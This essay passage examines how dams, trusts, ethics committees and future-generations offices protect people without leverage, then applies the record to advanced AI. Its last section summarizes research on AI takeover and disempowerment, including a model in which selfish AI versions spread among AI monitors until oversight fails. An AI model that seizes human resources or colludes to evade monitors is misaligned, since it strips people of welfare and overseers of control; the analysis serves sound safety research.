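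Udall (2024) is more pessimistic about resettlement. She counts 89 requests to the Panel that involved it, over half of all its cases, and the Panel investigated 32 of them. She concludes that the Bank keeps breaking its own policies and repeating the same omissions. Udall helped run the international campaign against Sardar Sarovar, so she is hardly neutral, and complaints reveal little about projects where resettlement went well. The Bank could be choosing safer projects on average while still making the same mistakes in those that displace people. But thirty years of published findings have not been enough to stop these mistakes.

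### Unpaid compensation in Lesotho

National governments have complaint bodies too, such as ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public agencies but usually can only recommend a solution. In Lesotho, successive ombudsmen have examined the Lesotho Highlands Water Project, a set of dams that sends water to South Africa under a 1986 treaty. The treaty requires that affected people's standard of living not fall.

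In 2003 an ombudsman recommended that Lesotho's dam authority pay interest at commercial bank rates on all overdue compensation (Thakalekoala, 2003, *Ombudsman releases report on Lesotho Highlands Development Authority and affected communities*). The authority was then making a first round of payments to communities that had lost grazing land, firewood, fish and medicinal plants. A second round of payments was due after a review in 2013, but the authority canceled those payments and later cited a consultant who had found no evidence of losses that called for compensation.

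Another ombudsman, Tlotliso Polaki, published an investigation in the first half of 2026, which *Ombudsman calls for full review of Lesotho-SA water treaty* (Motaung, 2026) quotes at length. At the end of 2025 the authority owed M142.2 million (very roughly $8 million) from the project's first phase and M6.8 million from the second. Polaki found the complaint of unreasonable delay "substantiated", with some cases unresolved since 2012, and the complaint that compensation rates were too low only partly substantiated.

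Many residents told her that the project's own complaints process did not work. The authority said it had resolved 81.5% of the cases that came through the Ombudsman, and that legal obstacles to changing the beneficiary were holding up 75 of the remaining 76. Sekoboto reports in *Ombudsman slams LHDA over Polihali social crisis* that the authority welcomed the findings and said it was already dealing with many of them.

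Lawsuits produced the largest payments. About 600 villagers from Bobete sued in 2020 over the canceled second round and won in the Court of Appeal in November 2025. The chief justice held that the authority could not use internal policies or technical reports to escape its duty to compensate, according to AllAfrica's *Lesotho*. The authority missed the court's 90-day deadline but eventually paid M8.2 million.

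Twenty other community associations then asked for the same treatment. They waited more than six months without an answer and sued in June 2026. The authority negotiated only after they sued. On October 20 the High Court made the resulting M89.9 million settlement an order, payable within 90 days, according to Mokhethi (2026), in *Lesotho Dam Authority Must Pay M90-Million in Long-Overdue Compensation*. Polaki's findings may have added some pressure, but the authority had known what it owed long before she published them. The new element was that it would probably lose in court to these associations as well.

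The settlement is only 8% larger than the sum due in 2013. If prices rose by 5% a year, the money will buy about 43% less than it would have then. Interest at 10%, closer to what a commercial bank might charge, would have more than tripled the original sum. The ombudsman's 2003 recommendation would therefore have been worth a great deal to these communities if anyone could have enforced it here.

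An ombudsman also depends on the government she investigates, and if it can lock her out of her office, she is in a weak position to press it to pay. In July 2026 Polaki arrived at work to find her office locked, despite a court order that temporarily barred the government from replacing her. Mpesi, Tsiane and Qhasho (2026), in *Feisty Ombudsman Polaki locked out of office*, trace the dispute to whether a constitutional amendment had extended her term, and there is no evidence that it was connected to the dams.

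People affected by the project's second phase have also complained to a lender. In September 2025, 18 communities with about 1,600 people went to the African Development Bank's mechanism about damaged homes, polluted water and inadequate compensation, according to *The State of the World's Human Rights; Lesotho 2025*. They asked for the project to stop until their concerns were addressed.

Polaki could at least obtain figures that the communities' representatives could not. In March 2023 the Seinoli Trust, which supports affected communities, asked the dam authority for its census and compensation records to check whether people had become worse off. The authority refused, calling the data its intellectual property. The trust sued that September, but the High Court did not hear the case until October 2026. In November the two sides agreed that the records would be released with names removed,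 and the court ordered the authority to hand them over within 14 days. Mokhethi (2026) reported in *Court orders Lesotho dams' authority to release data on affected communities* that the trust's lawyer had still not received them by the afternoon of December 1, the day the 14 days ran out.

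## Binding organizations to people who will never have leverage

The villagers in Lesotho eventually won their money by suing. Unborn people, animals and very young children cannot sue, vote, refuse or complain, so somebody else has to act for them and needs a reason to do so.

The Africans whom slave ships carried across the Atlantic also had little leverage over Britain. They could not vote there, and slave traders took their labor by force. Yet Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that organizations protect only people with leverage.

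### What Britain gave up

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the people transported as slaves, and soon afterward British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

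| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Less sugar for British ships to carry | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
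| Published total | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, not the published total. That total is right if you leave out exports to West Africa, perhaps because the first row already covers some of them.

Most of the campaign's total cost is business that Britain lost rather than money it spent. These losses are hard to estimate because they depend on how much the slave trade would have grown and what the merchants and shipbuilders did instead. The navy, diplomacy and compensation together cost only 0.14% of national income. Higher sugar prices bring this to 0.38%, which is more than the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996, but less than Norway's 0.81%. On the lowest reasonable estimate, the campaign was generous but not unique. Unlike most foreign aid, though, it also killed thousands of the donor's citizens and, in 1841, brought Britain close to war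 with the United States.

The patrols achieved little for most of this time. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post about research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, says the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Slave ships carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade ended only when the remaining importers stopped, notably Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867. Both acted under British pressure, which in Brazil's case included a short undeclared war.

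### Whether this was allied leverage

Most Britons had thought slavery immoral for decades without doing anything about it. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's eventual action to the growth of Protestant groups outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. These Dissenters believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also saw the slave owners as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who kept Dissenters out of universities and public office. Many had little respect for African cultures and were more concerned with reforming England. Fear of God seems to have mattered at least as much here as compassion, which Hume expected to be the only protection for people who cannot resist.

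Few Dissenters could vote in 1807. But petitions against the slave trade had collected about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92, almost a fifth of the adult male population. Many conservatives came to see abolition as a safer concession than widening the vote. After Parliament widened the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate. Between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. If a party led 54% to 46% and one Dissenter in five switched to its rival, it would lose 50.2% to 49.8%. Both parties therefore had good reason to keep the patrols against the slave trade going.

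The Dissenters supplied allied leverage, which explains much of what the politicians did but not why the Dissenters themselves acted. The enslaved had no leverage over the Dissenters, who paid the same taxes and high sugar prices as everyone else. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade even though they expected to lose exports if it ended. The case therefore refutes the view that only leverage counts, but supports the weaker view that conviction needs leverage to change what a government does.

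Some politicians had convictions of their own. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor in Parliament's votes on ending the patrols. This is evidence against a purely electoral explanation, although voters may have chosen those politicians because of shared principles.

Support for the campaign also had limits. From 1835 to 1846, tariffs that favored sugar from British colonies cost consumers more than £5 million a year. Parliament voted to equalize the duties after a mass mobilization, the only one in these years strong enough to defeat the abolitionists. Cuba and Brazil expanded their plantations to supply British shoppers, whose purchases helped finance the slave trade that Britain was paying for patrols to stop. By the late 1840s, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the record.

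### Whether Britain gained from abolition

Historians have attributed abolition to moral principle, economic interest and the resistance of enslaved people (summarized in Mullen, *Henry Dundas*, 2021). The best-known economic explanation, from Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), is that the West Indian colonies were already in decline, so Britain could afford to give up the slave trade that supplied them.

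The figures are hard to reconcile with this. British colonies' share of world sugar production was rising just before abolition, then fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. Their output shrank by nearly a quarter in 35 years, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled. The decline came mostly after abolition. The historian Seymour Drescher argued this in detail in 1977, and The New York Review of Books names several leading historians who agree, though Drescher acknowledges in *Antislavery Debates* (2011) that a few, including Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden, still dissent.

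A more plausible economic motive arose once British planters had lost their slaves, because they then stood to gain if foreign planters lost theirs too. But by the late 1830s these planters had almost no political influence, and nearly everyone else in Britain stood to pay more for sugar.

Prestige is harder to dismiss as a motive. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn describes abolition as imperial policy and notes that Parliament in 1807 expected the United States to ban slave imports the next year and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Arguments about prestige also helped defeat an 1850 motion to withdraw the African patrols. A government can gain prestige this way only if enough people already admire what it is doing, so the motive still depends on somebody's moral views.

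Enslaved people in British colonies had some leverage. Drescher notes that revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 strengthened the abolitionists and hastened emancipation. Captives being shipped to Brazil had no comparable way to put pressure on Britain, so its naval campaign against the slave trade is better evidence than emancipation of what a state will do for people who have no leverage over it.

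This is still only one case, and Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive they could find. They know of no other that clearly meets their definition. Legislators who want to protect people without leverage can't count on a similar religious movement, but they can try to create a legal duty.

### Trustees

The oldest such duty is a trustee's. The owner of property transfers it to a *trustee*, who controls it but has to use it for someone else, the beneficiary. The owner usually chooses the trustee, and the costs come out of the property. The trustee has to keep the property separate from his own, invest it carefully, keep accounts and take no profit beyond any agreed fee. If he breaks these rules, a court can replace him, undo some of his deals and make him repay the money. When the beneficiary is a child or has not been born, the court can appoint an adult to argue the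 beneficiary's case.

An English case from 1726, *Keech v Sandford*, shows how strict the duty can be. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have had the lease anyway. The trustee might have encouraged the landlord to refuse, and a child could never have found out. With a flat ban on such profits, a court needs to know only that the trustee profited, though this seems unfair to a trustee who was honest.

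The law affects how trustees invest. Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff (2007) studied American states that dropped an old rule favoring "safe" investments. After the change, banks and other trust institutions there held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their trust assets in stocks. The finding doesn't show how often trustees cheat or whether beneficiaries would do worse without the trustees' legal duty.

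A strict duty still needs someone to enforce it. A Hawaiian princess who died in 1884 left her land in trust to educate children. By the 1990s the trust was worth billions of dollars. The justices of the state's supreme court had chosen its five trustees, who were each collecting close to $1 million a year. All five had left by the end of 1999, but only after families protested, five prominent citizens published an exposé, the attorney general investigated and the federal tax authority threatened the trust's tax exemption. The pupils could not have made that last threat, which could have cost the trust a fortune.

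Enforcement is harder still when the trustee is a government. The United States holds land and money in trust for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government because it could not say how much it owed them. It fought the case for 13 years before settling for $3.4 billion, without ever producing a full account.

### Research ethics committees

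From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without properly treating them. The Service misled the men about their disease and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. A panel almost entirely of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended only after Peter Buxtun, a former Service employee, took the story to the press in 1972.

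Congress responded with a 1974 law that required committees to review research on people and created a commission to set out ethical principles. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) asked researchers to respect people's choices, to weigh risks against benefits, and to select subjects fairly. In particular, researchers should not pick poor patients, prisoners or minorities just because they are easy to recruit or manipulate.

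Before a study begins, the researcher sends the committee a plan and a consent form. An American committee has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. Parents consent for young children, but the committee also limits what parents can agree to. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, it can normally involve at most slightly more risk than everyday life. The university usually appoints the committee and pays for it, although drug companies often hire commercial ones.

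Unlike a lawsuit, this process does not require the subject to discover the harm or complain about it. It is hard to tell whether it works. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American committees and found plenty of evidence that the committees are inconsistent but almost none on whether they protect anyone. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, was still recommending that officials look for ways to measure whether they do.

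Direct evidence on whether review committees work is lacking, partly because nearly all the relevant research needs approval, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Serious harm is also rare. If review halved the rate of serious avoidable injury from 2 in 10,000 participants to 1 in 10,000, an experiment would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. We can therefore infer little about whether committees work from the lack of direct evidence.

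The indirect evidence is mixed. Abuses like Tuskegee would be much harder to get approved today, but changes in public attitudes and malpractice law may be part of the reason. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office sent three commercial review committees a dangerous plan for testing a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. Review also delays good research, which can lead to deaths, and a committee that people blame for injuries but not for delays will probably be too cautious.

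A committee's power ultimately comes from government funding. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a committee at Johns Hopkins University had approved. Federal regulators then suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. A university that ignores its committee risks a similar suspension.

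American laboratories have similar committees for animal research. Scott Plous and Harold Herzog (2001) had second committees review 150 proposals that other committees had already judged, and the two sets of decisions agreed no more often than chance would predict. The main federal law on laboratory animals excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are most of the mammals that laboratories use. The animals cannot object, and excluding them saves laboratories a lot of money.

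### People who speak for rivers and future generations

Future generations cannot sue because a person has to exist before going to court, as Burgers points out in *The future generation*. Judges often mention future generations but seldom rely on their rights. Some countries have therefore appointed people to speak for future generations or for parts of nature.

| Office | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it could block |
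|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River, New Zealand (2017) | The government and local Māori tribes, jointly | Mainly the government, under a legal settlement | Nothing by itself, but it can take part in legal proceedings |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales (2015 law) | The Welsh Government | The Welsh Government | Nothing |
| Future generations ombudsman, Hungary (2008) | Parliament | The state | It could ask authorities and courts to stop environmental damage |
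| Commission for Future Generations, Israel (2001) | The speaker of parliament | Parliament | It could delay bills by asking for time to comment |

The Whanganui office came out of a dispute over the river that began in the nineteenth century. New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person, with two people to act for it. They administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain laws must take its status into account and explain in writing how they did so.

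But the Act leaves officials free to decide against the river, and it does not limit existing private property rights or change anyone's rights to water. A hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the river's upper reaches since the 1970s, and its permits run until 2039. The new office therefore did not have to take on the most expensive dispute, over the diverted water, which may be one reason it was still in place in 2026. The chair of the tribal trust said that having representatives was changing how people see the river (Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (2021)). Her trust provides the representatives' administrative support, so she is not an independent source. Measurements comparing the river's health with that of similar rivers would be better evidence, but these are missing.

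In Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long term and make recommendations, which the bodies can reject if they give reasons. The office's best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh Government dropped a planned £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed. But the first minister cited the cost as well as the effect on wetlands, so he might have dropped it even without the commissioner's opposition.

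People cannot easily enforce the Welsh law themselves. The commissioner wrote that none of the few attempts to use it in judicial review had received a court's permission to proceed, according to the Caerphilly Observer. In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament found that public bodies were still putting short-term budget pressures first and that the law lacked the power to hold them to account (Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026)). The government was more positive that month in a written answer to the Senedd (2026), which credited the commissioner with helping to bring about a new duty on public purchasing. That is some evidence of influence, although the government appoints and funds the commissioner's office.

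In October 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, warned the government not to "take Wales backwards" ahead of another announcement about the same motorway.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had stronger powers but held them for less time. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in 2008, investigated hundreds of complaints and opposed several large projects, including a NATO radar station on a protected hill. In 2012 a new constitutional system merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. The future generations post became a deputy position under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who now decides whether to take up the deputy's proposals. Fülöp resigned in 2012.

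The parent office later weakened too. Amnesty International Hungary's *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights* (2025) recounts that an international body downgraded the office in 2022 for a lack of independence. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* reports that a new government took office in May 2026 promising to restore the rule of law. The deputy may therefore regain some independence.

Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and comment on bills. Members of parliament complained about the cost of his office and how far he could interfere in their work. When his term ended in 2006 they did not replace him, and in 2010 they repealed the law that created the post.

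### Who can abolish a safeguard

Safeguards seem to last when the constrained organization cannot easily remove them and somebody with leverage wants to keep them. The Israeli parliament created and funded an office to slow itself down, and could close it at will. By contrast, a dishonest trustee cannot repeal the law of trusts, which many wealthy families and charities want to keep. A university cannot abolish its ethics committee without losing federal grants. New Zealand's parliament could legally abolish the river's representatives, but that would break a settlement with tribes who can vote, sue and embarrass the government. The Welsh commissioner is an exception, perhaps because the government can reject the commissioner's advice and so has little reason to close the office.

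This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because there are so few offices to compare. Hungary's government was weakening many independent institutions in 2012, so it may not have been reacting to anything Fülöp did. An office can also last for decades without protecting anyone.

The duty probably works better if it is narrow. A court can check whether a child's money is missing, but it is much harder to show that a government has wronged future generations, since almost any policy helps some of them. A new motorway destroys wetlands that people in 2080 might have enjoyed, but it may also shorten their journeys.

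Alaska has given future generations something closer to a trust. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and other mineral royalties into a fund. Politicians may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has also paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, which gives living voters a reason to defend it. In 1999, when politicians asked whether they could spend some of the earnings on public services, 83% of voters said no. But the constitution does not protect the earnings, and in 2018 the legislature began using them to pay for government while setting dividends lower than the old formula would have produced. It still could not spend the principal unless voters approved a constitutional amendment.

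## Judging whether the record applies to AI far stronger than people

The organizations described so far were made of people, and all of them needed other people for something. Some researchers think that advanced AI could one day need nobody, and that humanity would then be like villagers whose valley a utility wants to flood.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints answers the physicist Stephen Hawking gave to the public in October 2015, including a version of this comparison. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." He was answering a teacher who had asked about the popular fear of "evil AI". Hawking agreed that malice was the wrong thing to worry about, and worried instead about an AI that is extremely good at pursuing goals that differ from ours.

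Comparing people to ants in an engineer's way may exaggerate how helpless people would be, since people, unlike ants, can plead their case, hire lawyers and call newspapers. But the comparison doesn't depend on so large a gap, because dam builders have shown much the same indifference to their fellow citizens. It also assumes that the AI would want something people have, would not need their help and would not care about them. Researchers dispute all three.

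### What states and markets have needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever seized power. In its account, economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make. According to the paper, pay for labor has been around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they sometimes refuse.

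If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, governments would rely on taxes on AI profits, and automated police would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that having the state share out the wealth AI produces, an obvious remedy, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

The main historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, governments that live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a state's need for tax revenue. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and oil platforms, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

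Being needed is also not enough to protect people. The sugar colonies depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had little leverage because their owners could force them to work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for people who can withhold their work, taxes or obedience.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed people to build chips and repair power lines, people who did that work would keep some leverage.

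### When a deal could leave people as well off as before

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out how much leverage people would need. The model divides a fixed pool of resources between people and an AI that gives no weight to their welfare. It makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI, only that the AI behaves as if it had goals. People can stay as well off as they were before AI only if

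share of resources they need < AI's dependence on them + cost they can impose on it.

Dependence is the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose without people's cooperation. The loss people could impose on it if the two sides failed to agree is also measured as a fraction of its full output.

If people need 30% of the resources, a dependence of 0.20 and a cost of 0.15 can be enough, because they add up to 0.35, but a dependence of 0.05 and a cost of 0.05 cannot, because they add up to only 0.10. The table shows why for an AI that could produce 100 with all the resources and people's full cooperation.

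| | Dependence 0.20, cost 0.15 | Dependence 0.05, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output without people | 80 | 95 |
| Output left after the cost people impose | 65 | 90 |
| Output if people cooperate and keep 30% of the resources | 70 | 70 |
| Would the AI accept this deal? | Yes | No |

The second row is the AI's disagreement point, meaning what it would be left with if there were no deal. An AI that would be left with 65% of the resources gains by accepting 70%, but one that would be left with 90% will give up at most 10%.

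This rule still applies to an AI that becomes ten times as productive if it needs people for a fifth of its output. But the damage people can do may not grow with the AI's output. Sabotage that destroys 15 units removes 15% of an output of 100, but only 1.5% of an output of 1,000.

The 30% is the share that would give people what they had before AI, so it would also shrink if AI helped them get more out of the same land and energy. In Mohseni's formula, a twentyfold gain in productivity over pre-AI levels would cut the needed share to 5%. A dependence and a cost of 0.05 each could then be enough. But if both fell to zero, no gain in productivity would help, because the AI would still lose output on every acre it left to people.

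Passing the test shows only that a good deal is possible. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half of what they had, an AI that bargains hard enough could offer them barely more than that half, even though it could have left them no worse off than before. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's variables. In 62% of them, a deal could benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about people, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they are not probabilities.

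### Who would keep leverage

People are many separate parties, and some have more leverage than others. If an AI needs electricians but can hire them in any of ten countries, the electricians will undercut each other until they get no more than they would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs them. A company that owns the only factory able to make a certain chip has much more leverage, like the village beside a mine's only access road.

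Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of people control the computing that the AI depends on. They can stay as well off as before, with no goodwill from the AI, until it can produce 92% of its output without them. Everyone else needs a lot of goodwill by the time the AI is half independent. The gap comes from his assumption that everyone else bargains less effectively and has more to lose in a conflict. If everyone else matched the 5% on both, they wouldn't need any goodwill when the AI is half independent either.

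Some researchers propose to govern AI by controlling chips and data centers. This could preserve a lot of leverage, but only for the government or company that held the controls. Everyone else would depend on that government or company, and would want votes or legal rights against it for the same reasons people did in earlier cases.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on what they own, as retired people do, so long as people and AIs accept the same law. But retired people can count on their savings because courts and police protect them from theft. If an AI were stronger than any court or police force, Mohseni argues, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a restraint built into the AI itself. People would then need the enforcing AI to care about them, or they would need the restraint to work, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, the same problem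 arises with the people who control it.

Law can still protect people for as long as the penalty is large compared with what the AI produces, because a penalty is one of the costs in Mohseni's rule. AIs that owned property might also want courts for their own disputes, much as wealthy families help to keep the law of trusts in place. But these AIs could support courts that protect only AIs.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

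Once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as a weight between 0 and 1 on human welfare, with the rest of the weight on the AI's own goal. Leaving people the share they need costs the AI some output, so it will do so only if

weight × people's welfare before AI > (1 − weight) × output given up.

The output given up grows with the AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from each unit of resources. With a needed share of 30% and Mohseni's figure of 0.63 for people's welfare before AI, the minimum weight rises quickly as capability increases.

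| AI's output per unit of resources | Output given up | Minimum weight on people's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.998 |

The exact weights mean little, because they depend on the units in which we measure welfare and output. The upward trend is more important, but it requires two further assumptions, one of which is that people's own productivity stays constant. If it rose as fast as the AI's, the needed share would shrink, the output given up would stay at 0.3, and the minimum weight would stay at 0.32.

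The other assumption is that the AI's goals are *insatiable*, meaning that no amount of resources satisfies them and that each extra unit becomes more valuable to the AI as its capability grows. Over 40% of Mohseni's 16,384 combinations required a weight of 0.9 or more under this assumption, but none did when he dropped it and held the value of the AI's goal constant as its capability grew.

In the answers that Tegmark reprinted, Hawking repeated an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a very intelligent AI will probably seek more resources, because they help with almost any goal. The argument gives some reason to expect AIs to want a lot of resources, but much less reason to expect them to want everything. An AI that runs a steelworks, for example, can find more iron useful without having any use for all the iron on Earth.

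Care may also be hard to maintain. If some versions of an AI leave 30% of their resources to people and others keep everything, the selfish versions will grow faster unless penalties take more than 30% of their resources on average. If a selfish version loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch more than 60% of them. Suppose the monitors come from the same population of AIs and would catch 90% if all of them were honest. As selfish versions spread among the monitors, fewer selfish versions get caught. Once they make up a third of the population, the share caught falls to 60% and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. This assumes that versions that keep more resources spread faster, but today developers decide which models to copy and which to retire.

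Mohseni's largest assumptions are that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder with them, and, in a conflict, suffer less and hurt them more. He argues for these assumptions but does not prove them. For example, new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and AI might then never become fully independent of them.

### Why even a predatory AI might hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, makes the best economic case against expecting disaster. Thompson accepts that an AI far more capable than people might be selfish and too strong to punish, and asks how much it would take from them. In his example, the AI wants zinc, which people own.

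If several such AIs compete and people can move, an AI that takes too much will lose its miners to a rival. If people can't move, the AI still has a reason to leave them something, because they will produce more zinc next year. The economist Mancur Olson argued similarly that dictators do better by taxing their subjects every year than by robbing them once.

Say the AI could seize 100 now and then only 10 a year from people who have lost the will to work, or could tax them 40 a year indefinitely. Taxing is better for the AI if

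discount factor × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

where the discount factor is how much it values something next year compared with the same thing now. Here the AI would tax people if it valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects such an AI to be very patient, since it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing powerful AIs to care only about the short term, which other researchers have proposed as a way to stop them from seeking power. Their proposal might still work if it kept an AI from becoming that powerful in the first place.

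Even an AI with only one chance to take what people produce might pay for it, because people could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, until the AI paid them in advance for more. Thompson borrows this idea from research on bandits and their victims in precolonial Africa. He concludes that people face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI ignores the future.

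History gives some reason to doubt that the powerful will keep people alive because they benefit from their work. China's government had a long-term interest in its farmers' harvests in 1959, but it took so much grain that millions of farmers starved. A very capable AI would presumably have better information about harvests, but better information would not have helped enslaved workers in the Caribbean. Sugar planters owned their workers for life, which should have given the planters a strong reason to keep them healthy, but they worked many of them to death because slave ships kept bringing replacements.

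Thompson's argument also needs a fourth condition, that what people produce remains worth having. His AI wants zinc and needs people to mine it, but a dam builder wants the valley itself, so the crops that could be grown there next year are no reason to let the farmers stay. Patience could even make things worse for people, because a patient AI has more reason to build machines that would use the same land and energy more productively than they do.

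Thompson replies that people would keep a *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI could do everything better, it might leave mining to people and spend its own time on something more valuable. This is correct but incomplete, because Mohseni points out that people's work must also be worth more than the resources they need to live on. An AI would lose output by supporting a worker who adds 5 units if it could produce 30 with the land and energy that support him. American farmers could still have found easy jobs for their horses after buying tractors, but the horses had to eat, and the number of horses and mules in the country fell by more than half.

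Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI to stop if it needs nothing from them but harms them as a side effect. This may be realistic, because an indifferent party will accept any payment that covers its costs. If DuPont's 70,000 neighbors had known about the pollution, they could have paid for the incinerator in 1984 at about $270 each, a small fraction of what the pollution cost them. But DuPont wanted the dollars they would have paid, whereas a self-sufficient AI might not want anything people could offer.

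Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gave an earlier reason why an AI might restrain itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might avoid building a second AI that specializes in acquiring power, because it could lose control of that AI just as people could lose control of theirs. This argument holds only if an AI can't become powerful without creating others whose goals differ from its own. Thompson chose not to rely on it and assumed that the AI can control its helpers.

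### Whether people who don't matter would be left alone

A different reply is that an AI that doesn't need people also has little reason to hurt them. In comments under his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less useful. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of a modern person's goals. Someone might have reason to fight them if they ran the world's governments, but because they don't, almost nobody tries.

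This is a good argument against expecting a deliberate attack, but it is much less reassuring about side effects, which cause most of the harm in the historical record. India's government flooded tribal villages because they were where it wanted a reservoir, not because they were a threat.

Barnett anticipates part of this objection, since people also harm wild animals mostly by accident, when they clear a forest or build a road. He gives three reasons to expect humans to fare better. Unlike animals, people can negotiate and make agreements. They may also be able to enhance their abilities and keep up. And today's AIs may want a general rule against harming weaker agents, because they will one day be weaker than more advanced AIs.

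The last of these is the most interesting, but such a rule need not include people. According to Hume, Europeans kept rules of justice among themselves but dropped them in their treatment of Indians. Being able to negotiate also did little for villagers whose agreement nobody needed. Steven Byrnes, who argued with Barnett in the same discussion, thought that AIs that didn't care about people could all gain by agreeing among themselves to take what people own, and that such capable agents would probably manage to agree.

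A broader version of Barnett's argument starts from how species usually treat each other. People have no dealings with most sea creatures, and they avoid jellyfish rather than try to exterminate them. More power doesn't obviously change this, because it makes conflicts easier to avoid as well as easier to win. An engineer with better tools can flood a valley more easily, but can also find a way to generate power without flooding anything.

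An engineer who is indifferent to a weaker party will choose whichever option is cheaper, even if the difference is a dollar. The weaker party's fate then depends on whether it occupies something the stronger one wants. Plankton do well partly because few people want the places where they live, while animals whose forests would make good farmland do much worse.

India's dams give a rough idea of what can happen to people with little political power. The dams displaced 16 to 38 million people, and official figures for some dams suggest that nearly half came from the Scheduled Tribes. If that share held for all the dams, they displaced roughly 8 to 18 million tribal people, out of a tribal population that had reached 84 million by 2001. Most tribal people therefore kept their homes, but a large minority did not. India needed only some of its valleys, whereas an AI with insatiable goals would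 keep taking more land.

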